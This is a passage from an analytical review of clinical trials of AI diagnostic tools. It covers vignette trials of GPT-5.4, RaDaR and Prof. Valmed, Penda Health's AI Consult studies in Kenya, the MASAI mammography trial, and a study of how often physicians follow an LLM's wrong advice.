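This produced 606 plans. Software graded them against the specialists' ratings, and its grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades matched each other. Like the benchmark, the trial measured the management of a case more than its diagnosis.

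Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources (adjusted P < 0.05). Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. The reported tests compared each AI condition only with conventional resources, so the trial does not show that supplying GPT-5.4 was better than letting physicians choose their own tools.

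Only 72 of the 101 physicians appear to have sent the assistant a message, and those who did sent an average of just 1.8 per case. The gap was wider when Wu and colleagues compared cases in which physicians used AI with those in which they did not. That comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because physicians who chose to use AI may have been more skilled or may have used it for particular kinds of case.

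The chat records are the best evidence yet on why assisted doctors fall short. GPT-5.4 often gave appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, the merged plans would have outscored both the physicians and the assistant as they had used it. The score of 85 in the example above shows the same missed gain. The specialists didn't consider cost in their ratings, though, so a merged plan might contain more tests than a clinic would want.

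Poor prompting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since these records show that the useful advice was already on the screen. The number of messages was also unrelated to the score. Distrust, haste or the scoring could explain the omissions. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have considered part of the answer, although the instructions asked for them. The grading software also often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down.

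The sample probably leaned towards physicians who like AI. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists, and 47 of the participants already used AI often or daily. Even these physicians ignored much of the advice, so those at a typical hospital are unlikely to follow more of it without training or a redesigned screen.

### RaDaR and rare diseases

The largest gain in accuracy comes from a trial of RaDaR (Rare Disease navigatoR), a model that writes out its reasoning before listing up to five possible diagnoses. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained it on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 artificial ones (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026). It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patient records can stay in the hospital.

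Chen and colleagues recruited doctors in internal medicine, paediatrics and neurology in January 2026. They randomised 84, of whom 76 finished. Each doctor received five real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test appeared. The doctor first diagnosed each case from memory, then tried again with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

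| | Internet search | Internet search plus RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct from memory | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

Doctors using RaDaR scored 21.4 percentage points higher (95% CI 11.2–31.7) than those without it, and took no longer. The analysis left out doctors who did not finish, and more of them seem to have been in the RaDaR group. Chen and colleagues had planned for 42 doctors per group. If both groups started at that size, six doctors dropped out with RaDaR and two without it. Even if all eight had scored zero, the RaDaR group would still have led by about 42% to 27%.

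Every doctor had committed to an answer before seeing RaDaR's list, but anchoring on that answer did not prevent this gain. The doctors got only one case in eight right from memory, so they probably knew they were guessing and were willing to consider a disease they had not thought of. More thorough writing cannot explain the gain either, because the reviewers scored only the diagnosis.

Doctors using RaDaR were wrong less often but, worryingly, confidently wrong more often. The percentages in the table correspond to 60 confident wrong answers in 180 cases with RaDaR (a third), compared with 39 in 200 without it (about a fifth). A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or refer the patient. Chen and colleagues call the confidence analysis exploratory, but a hospital testing such a tool should record confidence as well as accuracy.

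Every patient in the trial had a rare disease, and the doctors knew what kind of tool they were testing, so the trial could not measure false alarms. RaDaR also did better by itself on the hospital's records, where its five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 66.9% of cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that doctors in this trial also passed over some of the tool's correct diagnoses.

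Chen and colleagues also fed RaDaR the records of 113 patients visit by visit to estimate how early it could have helped. For 61% of the patients, it listed the final diagnosis before any doctor had recorded suspecting it. The average potential lead was 1.9 months, but this would have shortened a patient's wait only if a doctor had picked the right disease from a list of up to ten and acted on it.

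### Certified software in rheumatology

The ALLIANCE trial found that doctors using an AI tool can save time without becoming more accurate. The tool, Prof. Valmed, is an LLM that retrieves medical sources, and European regulators have cleared it for medical diagnosis (MedPage Today, 2026). Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the results on the preprint server medRxiv, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises them.

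In the trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries worked on complex rheumatology cases. It took place between October 2025 and February 2026, according to its registry entry, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*. The comparison group could use any resource except LLMs. The trial was open to rheumatologists and to doctors trained in internal, emergency and family medicine, dermatology and orthopaedics, according to Syfrah's copy of the entry.

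The share of cases in which the doctor's leading diagnosis was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional tools. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, which means almost no difference. But doctors using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those using conventional tools.

The comparison group was essential. A before-and-after study of doctors using Prof. Valmed would have found an improvement of 11 percentage points, but ALLIANCE showed that doctors improved just as much with a search engine and a second look at the case.

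Prof. Valmed's accuracy on its own largely explains the result. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. That is no better than a doctor with a search engine. The tool in ALLIANCE therefore had little extra accuracy to offer, unlike the much stronger one in Goh and colleagues' trial, which doctors failed to benefit from. Certification does not replace checking a tool's accuracy on the kind of case in which doctors will use it.

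In the figures Yesil Science reports, accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so doctors with Prof. Valmed made about as many mistakes in less than half the time. That supports a milder conclusion than Yesil Science's claim that the software merely speeds up confident mistakes. Saving almost two minutes per case is a real benefit if it holds up in practice. The risk lies in how the doctors saw the tool. The researchers noted signs of over-reliance, and the doctors rated its support more highly than the comparison group rated theirs, so a hospital that judged Prof. Valmed by a staff survey would conclude that it had improved diagnosis, despite the lack of a significant difference in accuracy.

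### The average effect across trials

The four main trials differ in almost every respect, including what they counted as success.

| Model and date | Doctors | Cases | With the tool, against usual resources | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, late 2023 | 50 in family, internal and emergency medicine | Up to 6 each, general diagnosis | Median score 76.3% against 73.7%, no significant difference | No significant difference |
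| Prof. Valmed, October 2025 to February 2026 | 82 in several specialties | Complex rheumatology | Leading diagnosis correct in 33.3% against 35.0%, no significant difference | 94 against 206 seconds |
| RaDaR, January 2026 | 76 in internal medicine, paediatrics and neurology | 5 each, rare diseases | Correct in 49.4% against 28.0% | 3.8 against 3.7 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 101 generalists | 6 each, requests for specialist advice | Modestly better plans (P < 0.05) | Not among the main results |

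In the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the results of earlier studies of clinicians working with LLMs. Bokov and colleagues cite this and a second review, and report that clinicians with LLM help outperformed clinicians alone on average for several diagnostic measures. The size of the effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case.

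That average is probably too favourable. Bokov and colleagues note a substantial risk of bias in the underlying studies and of publication bias, in which studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Wang and colleagues themselves call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They also found that doctors working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone, which fits the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.4.

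Across three studies in the review, clinicians with an LLM took 0.4 minutes longer on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences instead of chance, was 70%. Some tools probably save time and others add to it, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The review appeared in January 2026, too early to include the results for Prof. Valmed, RaDaR or GPT-5.4.

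### Which doctors and cases gain most

The largest gains seem to come when doctors struggle with the cases and the tool provides information that a quick search would not turn up. Both were true of RaDaR. The doctors in ALLIANCE also struggled, initially getting fewer than one in four cases right, but Prof. Valmed gave them no information they could not find themselves. GPT-4 did provide such information in 2023, but the doctors in that trial were already scoring about 74% and may have seen little reason to revise their answers.

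Beginners may benefit more than experienced doctors. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They took much longer, at 505 seconds per case against 287 with conventional resources. In orthopaedics, Li (2026) reported signs that an LLM narrowed the gaps between groups of physicians. That study was not randomised, and the physicians saw the same cases twice in one day, so some may have remembered them.

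Chen and colleagues found no sign that RaDaR's benefit to qualified doctors depended on years in practice, but 76 doctors are too few to detect anything except a very large difference. The same applies to their comparison of specialties, in which neurologists appeared to gain less than paediatricians (P = 0.135).

The biggest gap in the evidence is ordinary cases, because these trials mostly used difficult or rare ones. Wu and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward primary care visits. All the doctors were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and nobody followed them long enough to see whether they learned to use the tool better or stopped checking it.

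A hospital could run its own vignette trial, but a small gain would be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed 35 doctors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a difference of 5 points would require about 360 per group. A crossover design needs fewer doctors because it compares each doctor's results with and without the tool, but a single hospital would probably still have to work with others to confirm a modest benefit.

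## Testing the effect on patients

Vignette trials don't involve real patients, so to find out whether an AI second opinion improves health, researchers have to put it into everyday care and follow the patients. The most complete evidence on an LLM comes from two 2025 studies of a tool named AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors, but their patients did not clearly do better. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening came closer to showing a benefit, partly because screening is easier to test.

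### How AI Consult reads the record

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a supervised year of practice and then treat patients on their own. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool checks their work during a visit:

1. The officer types into the patient record as usual. Each time they leave one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medications), the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
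2. Standing instructions tell the model about Penda's clinics and Kenyan treatment guidelines, with examples of problems that deserve each colour of warning.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red, for a serious concern, opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
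5. The officer changes the entry or leaves it alone. After a change, the model checks the record again.

In one visit, a two-year-old had been vomiting, and the officer diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but left out the low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells in the child's blood test. After a red warning about the omission, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. In another visit, a yellow warning led the officer to note how often a baby with diarrhoea was passing stools, which mainly improved the record.

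Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, gives a more dramatic example in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow warning about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the advice helps about half the time and is seldom wrong. Her story shows that the tool can catch a serious disease, but not how many needless examinations it prompts for each one it catches.

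AI Consult warns about a diagnosis only after the officer has entered one, so it checks decisions rather than supplying first ideas. Its predecessor, from February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward.

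Penda adjusted the threshold for red warnings many times. Early versions showed too many about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red for missing vital signs. The tool also prompted clinicians for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. A hospital that buys a similar product should expect to spend weeks on these adjustments, and results published for one set of thresholds may not apply to another.

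### Fewer errors in the 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so Penda could count the warnings they would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits.

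A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after staff had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% CI) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
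|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22–41) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 14 |

The figures for diagnosis imply an error rate of about 35% without the tool and 29% with it. The rate without the tool is about eight times the 4.3% of consultations in which reviewers found a missed opportunity in English general practice. Penda's clinics may have a higher true rate, but the Penda study also defined error much more broadly. A diagnosis could count as an error if it said "bacterial infection" where "urinary tract infection" was possible, or if it left out an important second condition. Avoiding many of these errors may therefore have made little difference to patients.

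Agreement between the physicians was also weak. When two of them scored the same visit, their agreement on whether the diagnosis was an error was 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, not create one. A greater concern is that the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records of similar care.

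The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The gap was widest in visits where the clinician revised the record repeatedly.

### Ignored warnings and two deaths

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the warnings than for those who could not. Some warnings arrived too slowly or did not display reliably, and some clinicians did not realise how serious a red warning was.

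Penda made the software faster, and in March it began coaching clinicians and telling each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. In the first month, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6%, with a confidence interval from a 6% increase to a 17% reduction. Because Penda changed the software and also added coaching, the study cannot show which mattered more. The main result applies only to clinics that use the tool and also audit ignored warnings and follow them up.

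The left-in-red rate is useful for finding staff who ignore the tool. But a falling rate does not prove that patients are safer, because a clinician can clear a warning by changing the note without changing the care.

Two patients whose care led to safety reports died, one in each group. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The silent version generated several red warnings recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It generated several red warnings recommending oxygen and a new check of the child's breathing. The infant died early in the first month, when the pop-ups were unreliable and Penda did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

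Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths were potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the advice. That is plausible, but reviewers who know that a patient died tend to see the warning signs more clearly than anyone could at the time, and neither death shows that the tool saves lives. The infant's death shows that an accurate warning doesn't help the patient if the screen fails to display it or the clinician doesn't act on it.

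The study recorded 12 safety reports, seven of them in the AI group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the advice had caused harm. In three, the tool missed the problem and gave no red warning, which could have falsely reassured the clinician. These cases involved a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician overlooked.

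### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who scored the notes, and helped with the analysis and writing. The physicians didn't know which group each note came from, which limited the scope for bias, and OpenAI published the analysis code, though not the patient data. But OpenAI had a commercial interest and helped choose what to measure and how to present it, so the independent trial that followed deserves more weight.

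The results in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) support the claim that coaching and reliable software matter as well as model performance, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The study tested only one model, and the three missed problems suggest that a better one might have helped.

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but more than 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.23). Patients' behaviour may also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the antibiotic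 they wanted.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the stronger test, a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. The trial randomly assigned 52 officers to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. AI Consult ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

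The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned every patient on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event, and a third settled any disagreements. The patients, callers and reviewers did not know which officers had the tool.

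The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building AI Consult but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients after excluding those who were lost to follow-up or saw several officers. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55–1.08).

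### Why the adjusted ratio can favour the tool

The trial randomised officers, not patients, so the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the group without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics with a larger share in the AI Consult group were sicker, or more likely to come back for other reasons, AI Consult would appear responsible for the difference in the raw comparison.

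An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 128 of 5,000 (2.6%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure was common with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To correct for it, Agweyu and colleagues estimated the tool's effect with a model that gives each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate.

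The adjustment is sound and accounts for the tendency of patients of the same officer or clinic to resemble one another. The uneven mix of clinics most likely explains the reversal, but readers cannot check this directly because the paper's main tables give the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures. A result that changes direction after adjustment also depends more on the statistical model than one that points the same way before and after.

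### Why "23% fewer failures" is not an established effect

An odds ratio of 0.77 means the odds of failure were 23% lower, which is almost the same as 23% fewer failures when failures are this rare. The NPR story describes a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant because there were so few cases, which implies that the decrease was real and the trial was too small to confirm it. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. If AI Consult had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight (P = 0.13).

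In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The model behind these estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

The trial had little chance of detecting a benefit of this size. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for software that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored it, told NPR that a firm answer would need about 139,000 patients. Recruiting that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years, and the model would be obsolete before the result appeared.

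The number of patients needed depends on the outcome and the size of the effect. Under the trial's planning assumptions, about 45,000 would be enough to detect a 23% fall in treatment failure. The paper mentions more than 100,000 in connection with rarer events such as hospital admission and death, so Mateen's figure probably refers to those. Either number is more than a single hospital could enrol.

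The trial also leaves the tool's safety uncertain. It recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Among the analysed patients, 14 with AI Consult and 17 without it were admitted or died. These results are reassuring about common, serious harm, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harm or to show that the two kinds of care were equally safe.

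### Better-rated diagnoses and partly followed advice

The effect on clinicians' decisions was much clearer. Six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and diagnoses by officers with AI Consult were more likely to be rated good (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 95% CI 1.28–2.36). The results were similar for the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). If half the diagnoses had been rated good without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% were rated good with it.

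These ratings agree with the earlier study, and this time OpenAI did not choose the reviewers. But the reviewers again judged officers' notes, so the same caution applies. Measures that depended less on how notes were worded did not improve. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever was also about the same. In each group, only 5% to 6% of the patients whom officers identified as at risk of diabetes had a test for it.

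The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. At Penda's volume of over 1,000 visits a day, an error rate of 4% would regularly expose patients to bad advice. The panel saw only warnings that appeared, so it could not count the problems the tool missed.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions justified in only 28.4%. Even if all the justified decisions were among the 805 cases where officers did not fully follow the advice, at least 521 of those cases lacked justification in the panel's view. Some officers may have had good reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. But the result resembles the vignette trial of GPT-5.4,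 where doctors were shown useful advice and left it out of their plans.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the effect of making advice available and letting clinic staff decide whether to use it. Adding the coaching from the earlier study might have produced a larger effect, but it would also have made the service more expensive. The model itself cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. That comparison was not part of the original plan, and it leaves out the cost of software development and support.

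### From fewer errors to better health

A corrected diagnosis improves a patient's health only if the original error mattered, the new treatment works, and the patient can get it and take it. Researchers will detect the improvement only if it happens before follow-up ends. Each of these conditions reduces the measured benefit, because some patients won't meet it.

Better reasoning by clinicians may change outcomes only slightly in primary care, because much of the work involves common conditions that clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the trial, 60% of patients had a fever or an infection.

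The 2025 study implies that AI Consult prevents about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If we assume that one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent fewer than three failures per 1,000 visits, against a background rate of 20 per 1,000. That would be worth having at four cents a patient, but a trial of 9,691 patients would be unlikely to detect it.

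Some benefits also arrive after the outcome is measured. The two-year-old with anaemia might grow and learn better over the following years, but would count as a success on day 14 with or without the extra diagnosis. A clinician who catches high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later. Leaving out an unnecessary antibiotic mostly benefits other people, by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria.

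The comparison may also have hidden part of the effect. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk about cases. The trial began just four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool may have just spent weeks learning from it. Penda already ran regular audits and peer reviews, which left less room for improvement. AI Consult could therefore help more elsewhere, but staff at a poorly organised clinic might also ignore more of its warnings.

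The trial therefore shows that a dramatic short-term benefit is unlikely in a well-run primary care clinic, though a modest one remains possible. It doesn't prove that the tool improves patients' health, but a buyer who would pay a few cents per patient for better-rated decisions has reasonable evidence for doing so.

### MASAI and breast screening

Swedish breast screening already includes a human second opinion, because two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms need both radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports final numbers of 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the standard double-reading group, all enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022.

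The software, Transpara 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but most women no longer had a second human reader.

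*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents them alongside the trial's two earlier analyses.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
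| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Reference |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, often because she has symptoms. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% CI 0.65–1.18), so the apparent fall of 12% could be chance, like the 23% in Kenya. Unlike the Kenyan study, MASAI was designed to show *non-inferiority*, and did, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Radiologists did 44% less reading without detectable harm to the women, which matters in a specialty with too few doctors.

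AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, a statistically significant increase (ratio 1.29, 95% CI 1.09–1.51), but the value to patients is less certain. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers would probably have been caught at the next screening or never have caused harm. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they do not need.

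An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It argues that the extra cancers suggest a genuine benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to matter than the earliest changes, but some small ones grow very slowly. The trial also recorded fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or had reached a more advanced size (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging but too small to settle the question. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

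### Why screening is easier to test than general diagnosis

Screening looks for one disease, and a tissue sample can usually show whether a woman has it. A general clinic sees hundreds of conditions, and many patients recover without anyone learning exactly what was wrong. Agweyu and colleagues had to combine returning symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths into one outcome, and a tool might affect each differently.

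Interval cancers are also an outcome closely tied to the radiologist's task in screening. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks may be found within two years, and the trial can count it. Treatment failure in Kenya could result from a wrong diagnosis, but also from an unaffordable drug, a new infection or an illness that would have taken three weeks to clear anyway.

In MASAI, the software's score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and no one had to agree with the score first. A mammogram that scored 5 went to one radiologist, and one that scored 10 went to two. AI Consult could help only when an officer read the warning, agreed with it and acted. MASAI could also randomise individual women instead of clinicians, which made an uneven mix of clinics much less likely to distort the result.

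Colonoscopy has similar advantages. Sánchez reports two randomised trials of software that marks possible growths during the examination. With the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients rather than 40% in one trial, and in 29% rather than 20% in the other. But most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer. Even in these well-defined tasks, the evidence does not show that patients live longer.

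A hospital testing a general diagnostic tool can get some of these advantages by choosing a few serious conditions that become apparent soon after a missed diagnosis. For example, it could count patients sent home from the emergency department with chest pain or breathlessness who return within 30 days with a clot in the lung. Most hospitals see too few such cases to study them alone, so several would need to agree on a definition and pool their results. They should also count the extra scans that the tool prompts, which expose patients to radiation.

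## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

An AI tool can raise clinicians' average accuracy and still lead some of them to abandon a correct diagnosis. The change in the average reflects only the difference between the number of errors corrected and the number introduced. To count each separately, researchers have to record every clinician's diagnosis before and after they see the advice.

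### Two rates and a formula

Before the clinician sees the advice, the clinician is either right or wrong, and so is the AI. That gives four combinations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | The advice confirms the diagnosis | The clinician may give up a right diagnosis |
| **Clinician wrong** | The clinician may correct the error | Neither has the right diagnosis |

The *correct adoption rate* is how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The *correct resistance rate* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Researchers call these relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who accepts every suggestion has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and a doctor who ignores the tool has the reverse.

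Both rates measure behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A staff survey about trust therefore can't replace either rate.

Together with the four combinations, the rates give the effect of the tool on accuracy:

**change in accuracy = P(clinician wrong, AI right) × adoption rate − P(clinician right, AI wrong) × (1 − resistance rate)**

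P is the share of all cases in that combination. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the adoption rate was 8 out of 25 (32%) and the resistance rate was 3 out of 5 (60%). The change is 0.25 × 0.32 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.06, the gain of six points.

The formula assumes that advice changes nothing when the clinician and the AI are both right or both wrong. That is nearly true in practice, but studies should still report those cases.

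### The formula applied to CORA

The most detailed count of how often clinicians follow an LLM's wrong advice comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it finds too little, and shows the passages it used alongside its answer. The answers in this study came from Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers.

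Chanda and colleagues registered their plan in June 2026, before collecting any data. They then recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer unaided.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its sources, and rated whether each source supported the answer.
3. The physician kept the original answer or changed it.

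Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Subtracting from the study's totals gives the "both right" and "both wrong" numbers below.

| Before the advice | Decisions | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong |
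| Both wrong | 44 | All stayed wrong |

The physician was wrong and CORA right in 171 decisions (23.2%). Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these, an adoption rate of 64.3% (95% CI 56.9–71.4). The physician was right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions (6.5%). Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17, a resistance rate of 64.6% (95% CI 51.0–78.4). The formula gives 0.232 × 0.643 − 0.065 × 0.354, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, or 87 decisions (110 − 17 − 6), because physicians also abandoned six right answers that CORA shared, perhaps through slips or second thoughts.

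The study had no comparison group, so some of this gain may come from answering the same question twice, a problem that the ALLIANCE trial exposed. But unlike the doctors in that trial, the CORA physicians had no search engine, and they corrected none of their 44 wrong answers to questions that CORA also got wrong. If physicians were correcting many errors just by reconsidering, they should have corrected a few of these. This is weak evidence, since those questions were probably harder and the physicians had just seen a wrong answer to them.

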